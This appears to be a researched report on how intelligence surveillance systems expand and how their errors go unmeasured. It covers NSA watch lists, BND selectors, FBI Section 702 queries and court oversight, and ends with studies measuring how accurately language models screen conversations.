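Unlike scope creep, an expansion that a legislature openly enacts is written into law, where critics can read it and challenge it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. In April 2024, Congress widened the range of American companies that must help with this surveillance. It also allowed agencies to search the collected data for information about anyone seeking to travel to the United States. Goitein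 (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, asked a Senate committee to reverse both changes.

An expansion passed by a legislature may still be unlawful. In 2015 Germany's parliament extended the interception powers of the BND, its foreign intelligence service, to cyber threats. The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, declared the new power partly unconstitutional in *Strategische Inland-Ausland-Fernmeldeüberwachung durch den BND im Bereich der Cybergefahren teilweise verfassungswidrig* (2024), but let it continue until the end of 2026 at the latest. Legislatures can also authorise an expansion after it has happened. After journalists exposed part of the US Stellar Wind programme in 2005, Congress passed laws in 2007 and 2008 that permitted similar surveillance.

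### The NSA's watch lists

In the early 1960s, the FBI and other agencies began giving the NSA names of Americans to look for in the international messages it intercepted. The first lists mostly covered people and companies dealing with Cuba. After President Kennedy's assassination in 1963, the Secret Service added people it considered a threat to the president. No statute specifically authorised the lists, and no court approved the names.

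The lists became political in October 1967, when the Army's intelligence chief, William Yarborough, sent the NSA a cable asking whether foreign governments were controlling or influencing American peace groups and Black Power organisations. The Church Committee (1975), a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, later published the cable. In July 1969, the NSA gave the work a written charter and the code name MINARET. The charter covered Americans whose activities might lead to civil disturbances, even if they had no foreign connection. Under it, staff had to keep the NSA's name off the reports. Within four years of the cable, other agencies had added lists for drug trafficking and terrorism.

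A declassified paper in the National Security Archive gives a total of over 1,200 American names and describes the early procedures as informal. The drug list had about 450 more Americans. Together these make up the 1,650 citizens mentioned in Surf Wiki's *Project MINARET*, which also gives a figure of 5,925 foreigners. The names included Martin Luther King Jr. and Senator Howard Baker, who later sat on the Church Committee.

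The NSA's director, Allen (1975), told the committee that the agency had acted on requests from other parts of the government. He said the lists had helped to prevent a major terrorist attack and some large drug shipments, although secrecy rules had greatly reduced the value of the reports. If he was right, that was a reason to search for terrorists and traffickers, but not for King or Baker.

The NSA ended the programme in autumn 1973, after Attorney General Elliot Richardson questioned its legality. That was six years after Yarborough's cable and more than a decade after the first lists. The public learned of the lists in 1975, but learned only in 2013 that King and Baker had been on them.

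The declassified paper classes MINARET's watch lists under non-voice intercepts, so MINARET is mainly evidence about written messages. The same paper describes a separate interception of telephone calls, mainly to find drug traffickers, in which staff had to listen to every call and record at least part of it. Adding a name to a search of written messages took little extra work, but the NSA could screen only as many calls as its staff could listen to. Machine transcription has since removed much of that limit.

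### Selectors from a partner

The BND acquired new targets from the NSA. Under an agreement signed in 2002, the two agencies cooperated at a satellite interception station in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. The NSA supplied selectors, and the system automatically sent the NSA the communications that matched them. The agreement prohibited surveillance of Germans and Americans and allowed European targets only for a few specified subjects. The NSA had supplied about 690,000 telephone numbers and 7.8 million internet selectors by 2013, according to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015).

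Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, examined 39,082 selectors that the BND had rejected between 2005 and March 2015. In his report, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, he found that more than two thirds of the justified rejections concerned government bodies in EU countries. The 22,024 internet selectors for these bodies represented only 2,195 addresses and other identifiers, because the system needed a separate selector for each way software might encode an email address. About 12% of the selectors for EU governments had been active for up to 100 days, and 87% for longer.

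The BND had a filter to prevent this kind of misuse, and Graulich did not doubt its technical reliability. But its developers had designed it to protect Germans. It checked for signs such as the country code 49 or addresses that staff knew Germans used, and for years nobody programmed it to block other European governments.

In late 2005, BND staff noticed that the NSA was targeting telephone numbers of the aerospace companies EADS and Eurocopter, because the NSA had attached explanations to the numbers. The BND stopped using those numbers in January 2006. The NSA had also attached explanations to its internet selectors, but BND staff could not read them because the agencies used different database systems. Some of the people running the system did not know the text of the agreement. The BND rejected most of the European government addresses only from August 2013, after Snowden's disclosures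 and almost eight years after staff noticed the EADS and Eurocopter numbers.

The BND said the NSA generally accepted rejections. But Graulich reported an intense dispute between BND staff at Bad Aibling and NSA representatives over a list of about 1,800 email addresses, most of them belonging to European governments, that the BND had found in August 2013. BND staff said the Americans themselves had proposed the limit on European targets. Graulich accepted that a few of these selectors might have had a legitimate purpose, but not the addresses of entire government offices.

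He also noted that only a few in every thousand of the NSA's selectors were violations. That figure includes only the selectors that the BND rejected, so the true share could be higher. The number of communications that the NSA obtained through these selectors is also unknown, because the BND usually kept no lasting record of what it forwarded. The number may have been small, since the station mainly intercepted satellite links from crisis regions, and a European minister's call to a colleague at home would normally have travelled by cable.

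### The BND's own European targets

The BND had also been spying on Germany's allies for its own purposes. *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2016) describes an investigation of about 3,300 targets linked to EU or NATO countries, for which the BND had used some 15,000 selectors. More than two thirds of the targets were diplomatic missions. Others included ministries, companies, non-governmental organisations and the offices of heads of state or government.

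The BND targeted one such office because of a single telephone call about a kidnapping. It hoped to learn more about kidnappings, but the selectors the panel examined produced no relevant reports. The panel could not understand why the BND had not stopped using them much earlier. The BND also targeted an EU institution, and well over half of the resulting reports contained daily summaries of media coverage. It had knowingly targeted at least one German who worked there.

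Lists could grow because staff often took new selectors from the calls and messages of existing targets. If a known arms dealer calls a ministry, for example, the ministry's number appears in the intercept and staff can add it to the list. The next intercept may supply several more numbers.

It is harder to say how much of this was scope creep, because the BND's authorisation was so vague. The law allowed it to gather information abroad that mattered to German foreign and security policy. The government's list of priority countries and subjects did not exclude allies, so staff could justify targeting a friendly country's ministry by its contacts with a listed country. The BND's technical department considered the targets consistent with its instructions, and the agency saw little legal risk in this kind of surveillance. The panel judged about a third of the targets very probably lawful. It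 thought that many of the rest might be acceptable in individual cases, but that a considerable number were unlawful.

The BND had not recorded its reasons for choosing each target, so the panel could only partly reconstruct those reasons from old reports. Staff began discussing the problem in spring 2013, before Snowden's disclosures. The head of the Chancellery, which supervises the BND, learned of it that October and ordered the BND to stop, but the government did not properly inform the oversight panel until October 2015. By then, some targets had been on the list for years.

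### Listening for COVID-19

Operators can also use a system for a new purpose without screening new people. Jails bought the Verus software to find evidence of gangs, violence and other crimes in prisoners' calls. In spring 2020, jails and prisons began using it to search the same calls for mentions of the coronavirus. The change required only new search terms, because Verus was already transcribing the calls. The Intercept reported on the searches that April.

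LEO Technologies, which sells Verus, said the searches could find infections early. This was a serious argument, because the virus could spread quickly in crowded cells and some prisoners may have told their families about symptoms that they hid from staff. But word searches were a poor way to find sick people. A search for "sick" would also find a prisoner who was sick of the food, or one whose grandmother had caught the virus. Medical tests would have been much better evidence, but they were scarce.

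Calls about an outbreak can also reveal what prisoners think of the jail's response. In Suffolk County, a prisoner's claim of a cover-up ended up in an official report. A 2021 Thomson Reuters Foundation investigation, published by BusinessLIVE, also found that the authorities in Calhoun County, Alabama, had used Verus to find calls in which prisoners said the jail was clean, because these might help the jail fight lawsuits. Neither use protected anyone's health. Securus went further when it used stored calls to train a language model, as did New York when it made the voices of people outside prison searchable.

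### New searches of old data

Surveillance under Section 702 also collects the calls and messages of Americans who communicate with the foreign targets. The FBI may search this material for a particular American if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence information or evidence of a crime, but many of its searches did not meet this standard.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the rules for the programme, found a large number of unjustified searches in 2018. According to *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019), the court was particularly concerned because the FBI's policy was to search the data routinely and as much as possible. The court wanted staff to write down their reasons before reading the results of a search about an American. The government argued that better record-keeping would take staff away from investigations and discourage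 them from searching.

Some of the later searches concerned political activity. The FBI searched for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest after George Floyd's murder in 2020. Staff wanted to know whether the bureau had any information linking them to terrorism, but had no specific reason to suspect such links. An analyst also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department lawyers reviewed the search and concluded that only eight of the names or other identifiers had sufficient ties to foreign influence to justify searching for them.

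The FBI also searched for public officials. In 2022, an analyst searched for a US senator and a state senator using only their last names. There was information that a foreign intelligence service was targeting both, but the Justice Department decided that the search did not meet the standard. Later that year, another employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about alleged civil rights violations by a police chief.

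Justice Department reviewers found these cases and reported them to the court. The searches about the protesters and donors became public in May 2023, when the government released a court opinion from the previous year. By then, the searches about the protesters were almost three years old. Goitein adds that between 2018 and 2024 the FBI never complied with a requirement to get a court's permission before reading Americans' communications in certain criminal investigations. The full number of searches about Americans is unknown, partly because the FBI did not track those made with some filtering tools.

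### Cheap search terms and long storage

In all these cases, expanding the system took little work. The NSA could send the BND thousands of selectors automatically, and the FBI analyst could check 19,000 donors in one search. Someone who had to look up each donor separately would probably have stopped early, or at least have had to explain the delay to a supervisor.

Lists also grow when nobody removes old entries. If an agency adds 10 names a week and deletes none, it will have 5,200 after ten years. If each name expires after a year unless someone renews it, the list will level off at about 520 plus the renewals. The German oversight panel recommended a similar check in 2016, in which software could prompt staff to reconsider any selector that had produced nothing useful. This would not catch a selector that produced useful information about an improper target, so someone would still have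 to review the reason for using it.

Long storage creates a different problem because staff can search the data for purposes nobody had considered when the agency collected it. American agencies generally keep Section 702 data for at least five years. They collected more than 250 million internet communications under this law in 2011, and five years at that rate would leave at least 1.25 billion in storage. The number of targets rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024. Goitein estimates that the agencies now collect close to a billion communications a year, although the government has not published a newer total. An American who had an innocent conversation with a foreign target in 2020 could appear in a search about a protest several years later.

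### Systems that agencies narrowed

Agencies have cut back programmes other than MINARET. In May 2015, the BND suspended its use of the NSA's internet selectors because it could not read the reasons for them. A 2016 law limited the circumstances in which the agency could target EU institutions and citizens when intercepting foreign communications from inside Germany. The BND also created a unit to check its own selectors, with two people reviewing each change. The *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2021) reports that a later inspection found no violations of the BND's governing law. This is good evidence that the reforms improved control of the BND's own selectors, but the inspectors did not examine those supplied by foreign partners.

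In 2021 the FBI changed its search software so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data, which had previously been included by default. The number of search terms about Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the following year. A few very large searches for possible victims of foreign hackers had inflated the first figure, so the new setting accounts for only part of the drop. Still, many of the earlier searches had probably included the data only because staff hadn't turned the option off.

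Until 2017, the NSA's Upstream programme collected messages that mentioned a target's email address or telephone number, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. If one email in a bundle mentioned the address, the NSA could obtain the whole bundle, including unrelated messages. The rules prohibited staff from searching Upstream data for Americans, but in October 2016 the government told the court that staff had broken this rule more often than it had previously reported. The NSA then stopped collecting these messages and, as Benger and colleagues describe, destroyed the internet data it had gathered through Upstream, which staff could otherwise have gone on searching for years. Congress later required the government to notify it and wait 30 days before resuming this kind of collection.

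## What courts and oversight bodies found, and what they could not see

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned of the improper Upstream searches because the government reported them. The court has no inspectors at the NSA or the FBI, and its judges rely mainly on what government lawyers tell them. Since 2024, they must also hear from outside advisers before approving the yearly Section 702 rules. If agency staff misunderstand their own software, the judges probably will too.

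### The NSA's alert list

In 2006, the court began letting the NSA collect Americans' call records in bulk. Analysts could search the records for a number only if the NSA reasonably suspected, based on specific facts, that the number was linked to terrorism. The agency also automatically compared each day's new records with an alert list of numbers that interested its analysts, and flagged any match. The NSA told the court that the numbers on this list had met the same standard.

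In January 2009, government lawyers told the court that the NSA had not approved most of the telephone identifiers on its list under the court's standard. The list then held 17,835 identifiers, of which 1,935 had been approved and 15,900 (89%) had not. The NSA explained that staff had thought the restriction applied only to searches of archived records, not to comparing new records with the list as they arrived. It also admitted that no one person had fully understood how the system worked.

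Judge Reggie Walton found the first explanation hard to believe. In March 2009, he wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For the next six months, the NSA needed the court's permission for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies.

The judges had renewed the programme for more than two and a half years on the basis of a false description. They could not have discovered the error from the NSA's reports, but anyone with access to the list could have found it by counting the approved entries. The list screened call records, not speech, but the same mistake could occur with any system that checks new material automatically, because staff may assume that rules about searching apply only to searches people run.

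### Faulty deletion

Software errors can also break rules that everyone understands. The FBI must generally delete Section 702 material that nobody has reviewed within five years after the certification it was collected under expires. A certification, renewed each year, sets out what the agencies may collect. In November 2020, a coding error in an update stopped one FBI system from deleting emails and chat records that had no attachments. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the FBI kept about 72.4 million items from several kinds of national security surveillance past the date for deletion. Staff opened 130,514 of them after that date and passed on information from them 193 times.

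Another fault arose from software that marked some items as empty so that staff could skip them. The deletion program treated any marked item as one that a person had reviewed, and could therefore keep it longer. Some of the "empty" items were emails with information in their headers, or chats in a format the software did not recognise. The FBI switched off the labelling in October 2024. It could not determine how many items it had wrongly kept, because its records did not distinguish staff's marks from the software's. The court thought the harm was probably small, since items marked as empty would contain little.

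### When a filter becomes a search

The April 2024 law that widened Section 702 also tightened the FBI's rules for looking up Americans. Before searching for an American's name or email address, for example, staff must write down specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence. A supervisor or FBI lawyer must approve the search, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department must audit it within 180 days. These rules apply only to a "query", so their scope depends on what counts as one.

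In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of an FBI tool that listed the "participants" who had communicated with a target, at least sometimes with the number of times each one appeared. An agent chose a case file or a target's account to produce the list, and could then select a participant and read that person's communications. The FBI had not treated this as a query, so it had not counted these searches, and agents probably had not obtained approval or recorded their reasons.

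There is an innocent explanation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the tool as a menu for narrowing results, and officials did not at first regard using it as a separate query. People who sort an inbox by sender would not normally call that a new search. But a target may have hundreds of contacts, and the menu let an agent go straight to one American among them. The rules exist to control this step, because the American was not a target and no court had approved surveillance of that person.

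The Justice Department's lawyers eventually rejected the comparison with sorting on technical grounds as well. In February 2025, they told the court that selecting a participant ran a new query on the raw data, using the participant's account as the search term. The FBI shut down the tool in early 2025 and promised to notify the court before using it again. The lawyers lacked the historical data needed to check whether the earlier searches had been justified.

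The court was also dissatisfied with an automated NSA system that searched Section 702 data for identifiers the agency was already targeting under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that covers much of its surveillance abroad. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the statute does, so a proper target under the order might not justify a search under Section 702. The government replied that internal policies made the two definitions match in practice, and that suspending the searches would seriously weaken the NSA's reporting. The court did not think the evidence fully supported the first claim and demanded more evidence.

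### What the official counts leave out

The FBI reported 57,094 searches about Americans in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Supporters of Section 702 cite the fall as proof that the reforms worked. But *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a Just Security article that argues for requiring warrants, points out that these figures exclude searches made with the participants tool. Each reporting year runs from December to November, and the FBI used the tool until early 2025, so the totals for 2024 and 2025 are too low. Earlier totals may be too low as well, because it is unclear when the FBI began using the tool.

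The published number also used to be the number of searches the FBI made, but it now approximates the number of Americans the FBI searched for. If an agent looks up one person five times, the old method would count five and the new one about one. Part of the decline from the millions of searches reported for 2021 therefore comes from this change.

The count can also miss ordinary searches. A quarterly government report from December 2024 listed 2,275 searches about Americans and 56 cases in which staff had wrongly recorded that a search was not about an American. The Justice Department's full audit covers only searches the FBI has identified as being about Americans. Reviewers found these 56 errors, but they would have to check the searches marked as not about Americans to find any others.

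The published compliance rates have the same gap, because they cover only searches that the FBI identified. A staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which oversees counterterrorism programmes, gives a rate of 98.66% for the year after the 2024 reforms (*Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*, 2026). A fact sheet from ODNI, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, gives 98.9% (*Section 702 By the Numbers*, 2026).

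A few thousand unrecorded searches could greatly change the rate of justified searches. Suppose the FBI recorded 5,500 searches, 99% of them justified, but agents made another 5,000 unrecorded searches with a filter, only half of them justified. The true rate would be (5,445 + 2,500) / 10,500, or about 76%. The real number of filter searches could be much smaller, and agents may have had good reasons for nearly all of them, but nobody can tell without records.

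An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one office. Justice Department lawyers reviewed 19,364 searches, mostly from 2024, in 17 FBI field divisions and found that 171, or 0.9%, did not meet the standard. In one division the share was 11.6%, and in several it was zero. The staff report also describes how one analyst's misunderstanding raised the FBI's overall error rate for a six-month period from 1.61% to 5.29%.

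There is still good evidence that the FBI's behaviour improved. In *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier seemed to have stopped. Most of the remaining errors were administrative, such as typos. However, the inspector general relied largely on other officials' oversight reports and on 26 interviews, and warned that one year of results could not show whether the improvement would last. The FBI's audit office had more than a dozen vacancies.

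FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general that agents might be avoiding searches they ought to make. Some blamed "audit fatigue" and the fear of punishment for a mistake. The decline in searches could therefore reflect fewer pointless searches, fewer useful ones, or more work done with tools whose use nobody counted. Meanwhile, searches about political, religious and media organisations or their prominent members rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested operational need and greater familiarity with the rules as reasons, but had not formally studied the increase.

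### The secret ruling of March 2026

On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved Section 702 collection for another year, in an opinion that remains classified. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement. Its briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026) summarises reports in The New York Times and The Washington Post that the FBI had been using a second filtering tool, similar to the one it shut down, without following the 2024 rules. The NSA and the CIA were reportedly using similar tools. *Senators* (2026), an article on the website VPNLab, cites a WIRED report that the court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records.

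If these reports are right, the 2025 counts are incomplete for all three agencies. They do not show how often analysts used the filters, how many Americans they looked up or whether the searches were justified. Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the opinion and wants a warrant requirement, wrote to colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" (Wyden 2026). The details are in a separate classified letter.

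The government has kept the opinion secret despite repeated requests. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked for its release by May 15 so that senators could read it before debating the law. The 180-day legal deadline passed on September 13. A year earlier, the government had published the previous opinion after 178 days. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6, and on November 24 the privacy group EPIC sued for the document. It was still unpublished on December 4, according to the news site anoni.net in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

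### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, because Congress did not agree on an extension. Collection continues because the law preserves court orders that were in force on that date until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Telephone and internet companies must still comply, and the court keeps its oversight powers. The Brennan Center calculates that the order now authorizing the programme, which the public cannot read, runs until March 17, 2027.

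Unless Congress acts before then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a major change for a programme with an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. But the end of Section 702 would not necessarily give courts more control over all this surveillance. In June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

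As of November 18, Congress could still restore the law unchanged or add a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Members of both parties want to act before the new Congress takes office in January, possibly by attaching an extension to the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose a quick renewal without major reforms.

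The government's case for Section 702 rests mostly on how much intelligence it provides. According to the oversight board's staff, 63% of the articles in the president's daily briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA, up from 59% a year earlier. The staff also credit the programme with helping to capture terrorists, defend infrastructure against cyberattacks and intercept drugs. They say searches about Americans helped to stop several threats to life and infrastructure, though the public version of their report gives few details outsiders could check.

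These are strong reasons to keep some form of foreign collection, but weaker arguments against a warrant requirement. The 63% covers information about foreign targets as well as Americans, and only searches about Americans would need a warrant. The figure also measures how often briefings used the information, not how often it was unavailable elsewhere. Critics argue that the small number of recorded searches makes warrants more practical. Defenders can reply that an agent may need to search before having enough evidence for a warrant, for example to find out whether a foreign hacker has contacted a possible victim.

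The board's endorsement carries less weight than its earlier reports did. The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight, but only one remained when it issued this report. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union complained to Nextgov/FCW that the board was no longer independent (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). The report's compliance figures match those from the court and the inspector general, so the doubts apply mainly to the board's judgement of the programme's value.

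### Suing without proof of interception

People who suspect that an agency has intercepted their calls may be unable to get a court to consider the question. The German lawyer who sued over the BND's 37 million matches lost in 2014 because he could not prove that his own emails were among them, as the federal administrative court required. The BND had deleted the irrelevant matches, which protected his privacy but also meant that neither he nor the court could find out.

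In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often spoke to people abroad whom the government might target. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the plaintiffs had not shown that interception of their communications was "certainly impending".

Criminal defendants have a better chance of challenging the surveillance, because the government must notify them if it uses evidence from Section 702 against them. People whom the FBI looks up but never charges get no such notice. In one criminal case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that searching the data for an American must be judged separately from the collection under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The trial court later held that the searches in that case had been unconstitutional. The surveillance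 court instead judges such searches as part of the whole programme and does not require a warrant for each. Three appeals courts have upheld the collection itself.

Complainants had less to prove before Germany's constitutional court in 2020. Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders directly challenged the law on the BND's surveillance abroad, so they had to show only that the surveillance was likely enough to affect them. The court ruled that the constitution protects foreigners' communications even outside Germany. It declared the law invalid but left it in force until the end of 2021 so that parliament could replace it.

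The court also ruled that inspectors must be able to examine individual decisions, filters and other technical tools, and that promises of secrecy to foreign partners may not block their work. This was important because inspectors had previously been unable to examine the partners' selectors. Parliament created a new supervisory body, the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022.

The 2024 ruling on cyber threats concerned a different law, the G 10. The court found that the law did not adequately require the BND to remove purely domestic communications or protect the most private conversations of foreigners abroad. The law also let the BND destroy its records too soon for a proper review, and the part-time commission that approved the surveillance did not sufficiently resemble a court. The BND can keep using its power to search for cyber threats after December 31, 2026 only if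 a valid replacement is in force. The ruling does not affect the BND's G 10 searches for other dangers, such as terrorism.

The European Court of Human Rights considered British bulk interception in 2021. Six years earlier, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special British court, had found that GCHQ kept one human rights group's communications too long and selected another's without following its own procedure. The tribunal named the wrong organisation as the victim of the first violation, and a few days later corrected this to Amnesty International. The tribunal can inspect secret records and does not require complainants to prove interception first, whereas a court that demanded such proof from Amnesty at the outset would not have found the violation.

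The European judges praised this tribunal but ruled that the interception system violated the right to privacy. A government minister, rather than someone independent, had approved the warrants. Applications for warrants did not describe the categories of selectors, and staff could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. The judges allowed governments to keep bulk interception if it had safeguards at every stage, from the first authorisation to a review afterwards. By then, Britain had passed a law under which judges also approve warrants.

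Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court applied similar standards in November 2025, when it ruled that the intelligence service's surveillance of radio and cable traffic violated the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft and several individuals had brought the case. A higher court had decided in 2020 that they were entitled to a review even though they could not prove that the service had intercepted their communications. The administrative court found that the law did not ensure that the service used only relevant and accurate data, failed to protect journalists' sources and lawyers' communications, and gave people no effective remedy. But it let the surveillance continue and gave lawmakers five years to correct the faults.

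### Who measured errors

The bodies differed greatly in what they could examine:

| Body | What it could examine | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court | Secret filings and compliance reports | Received rates of rule-breaking from government lawyers |
| Justice Department lawyers | FBI search records | Measured rule-breaking, but had no data on the filter searches |
| Justice Department inspector general | Internal documents, oversight reports and interviews | Relied on others' rates |
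| US oversight board's staff | Classified material and answers from agencies | Relied on others' rates |
| German constitutional court, 2020 | Laws, written submissions and evidence at a hearing | Recorded a disputed figure for one filter |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2021 | Laws, submissions and British findings | None |
| Swiss administrative court, 2025 | Laws and the intelligence service's answers | None |

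The American rates measure whether staff had an acceptable reason to search and followed the procedure, which is very different from measuring precision and recall. An agent may have a good reason to look up an American and find nothing, or break the rules and find a terrorist. According to Just Security, based on government statistics, 62% to 98% of warrant applications would be unnecessary if agents could first check whether an American had been in contact with a target. This implies that most searches about Americans find no such contact, even though almost all recorded searches comply with the rules.

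A court can get better figures if it insists. In 2011, the surveillance court learned that Upstream's bundles included messages entirely between people in the United States, which the NSA could not legally collect. NSA staff then examined a random sample of 50,440 of about 13 million items from a six-month period. From this and further estimates, Judge John Bates concluded that the programme could be collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year. He ruled part of the programme unlawful, and the NSA tightened its rules for storing and using the bundles.

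That sample consisted of internet messages and tested only whether the filter kept out domestic communications. It did not measure how many of the foreign messages were relevant or how many relevant ones the NSA had missed. No comparable public test exists for the software that transcribes intercepted calls, searches them for words or identifies the speakers. Germany's 2020 ruling would allow inspectors to run such a test, because it requires that they have access to the filters, but they would need technical staff and a set of recordings whose correct results are already known.

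## How language models screen conversations, and how their errors are measured

Researchers outside the agencies have begun to measure how accurately large language models pick out relevant material, mostly in written text rather than intercepted calls. A large language model learns from text to predict the next word, like the language models in speech recognisers, but it can also follow instructions in ordinary language. An agency can therefore instruct it to identify what a conversation is about instead of which words were spoken.

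### Four operations on one harmless call

Suppose Rosa phones her cousin about their friend Danny and says, "He's home at seven. We hide in the kitchen with the lights off, and when he opens the door we hit him with the confetti cannons. Don't text me, he reads my phone." A word list that includes "hit" or "cannon" flags this call.

The agency can give a language model the transcript and written instructions, and ask it to judge the transcript against them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of people's conversations with chatbots, includes an instruction for finding messages in which users express an intent to hurt others. The instruction covers threats, plans and requests for methods, and excludes fiction, video games and metaphor. A model that follows it should dismiss Rosa's call. But if the speech recogniser drops the word "confetti", the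 transcript will describe an ambush with cannons, and the model may well flag it.

The agency can also search by meaning. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review article, contrasts this with an ordinary index, which lists the documents containing each word. An index by meaning represents each document as a vector, much as a voiceprint represents a speaker, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software converts the query into a vector too and returns the closest documents, even if none is relevant. A search for "surprise party" could find Rosa's call although nobody says either word. A search for "planning an ambush" could also find it.

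Unlike a word list, a language model can summarise a call. The summary "Rosa and her cousin plan a surprise for Danny at seven" would save a reviewer from listening to the recording. If the model instead summarised the same call as "Rosa plans to attack Danny at home", it would leave out the surprise, which is what makes the call harmless.

Finally, a model can extract names, places and times from many calls and link them. If Rosa had ordered four cannons from a party shop the day before, a correct link would explain the plan, but a wrong one might connect her to a different Danny, whom someone really has threatened. The risk of error grows with each link. If a conclusion depends on five links and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all five are right only 77% of the time. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026), a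 case study of one suspect's phone, therefore proposes separate scores for extracting facts and for connecting them.

### Models that listen to the recording

Some language models accept audio directly. An encoder processes the audio first, as in newer speech recognisers, and the language model then processes the encoder's output alongside its written instructions, so it needs no separate transcript. In principle, it could detect Rosa's laughter. But without a transcript, a reviewer who disagrees with the verdict can't easily tell whether the model misrecognised the words or misjudged them.

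There is little evidence on which approach makes fewer mistakes. *TriageSim* (2026) tested models on simulated conversations between patients and emergency medical staff. The models judged urgency about equally well from audio, machine transcripts and the original text, but in each case they showed only fair agreement with the correct answers. Simulated consultations are probably much easier to hear than police recordings. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) concluded that automatic transcripts from small, older versions of Whisper were not good enough for analysing critical incidents filmed by body cameras.

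### Results on rare messages and documents

The best evidence that models reduce false positives by reading context comes from drug slang. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) examined 5,895 Twitter posts containing "smack", which can mean heroin or a slap. Only 28 were about opioids. A word list containing "smack" would flag all 5,895, while GPT-5 flagged 30. Of those, 25 were relevant, and the labeller had marked the other five as unsure.

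The table compares this result with two others. Newer models have since replaced those in the table.

| Material | Relevant items | Model or product | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts containing "smack" | 28 of 5,895 (0.5%) | GPT-5 | 83% | 89% |
| Same posts | 28 of 5,895 (0.5%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 89% |
| Same posts | 28 of 5,895 (0.5%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 96% |
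| Teenagers' private messages | 40 of 7,525 (0.5%) | Llama 4 Scout, two passes | 18% | 60% |
| Documents for a lawsuit | 73 of 1,000 (7.3%) | Relativity aiR | 29% | 88% |

The private messages are the closest of these to intercepted conversation. Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, tested a language model on Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. The model read each message along with the previous 50. It found 24 of the 40 harassing messages and wrongly flagged 109 others. A standard toxicity classifier found 13 and wrongly flagged 135. The model tended to miss indirect hostility, such as a remark that someone had loathed a person for years.

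Relevant items were equally rare among the "smack" posts, so the base rate can't explain the difference in precision. The models and the questions both differed. It is usually clear whether "smack" means heroin, but an insult between friends may be a joke. Even people found harassment hard to recognise. Two labellers agreed on 97.2% of the messages, mostly because nearly all were harmless, but their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.112. Deciding whether two callers are seriously planning a crime is probably more like recognising harassment than interpreting "smack".

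Language models are not always better than older software at finding relevant lawsuit documents. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a law firm's test on an archive about the opioid industry. The language-model product's recall of 88% had made headlines because an older program had reached only 64%. But staff had removed some documents from the older program's results, and they often disagreed with the expert whose judgements counted as correct. When Cormack and Grossman compared the methods on the same task, the language model had no clear advantage. Another older method, trained on 2,000 labelled documents, did about as well and ran in seconds on an ordinary computer once the documents had been converted to vectors.

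The product also flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents. At that rate, if one call in 10,000 were relevant, precision would be about 0.05%.

Models can also make the same mistake as a word list. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that a model screening for studies of open-source software accepted a paper on diabetes because it mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin.

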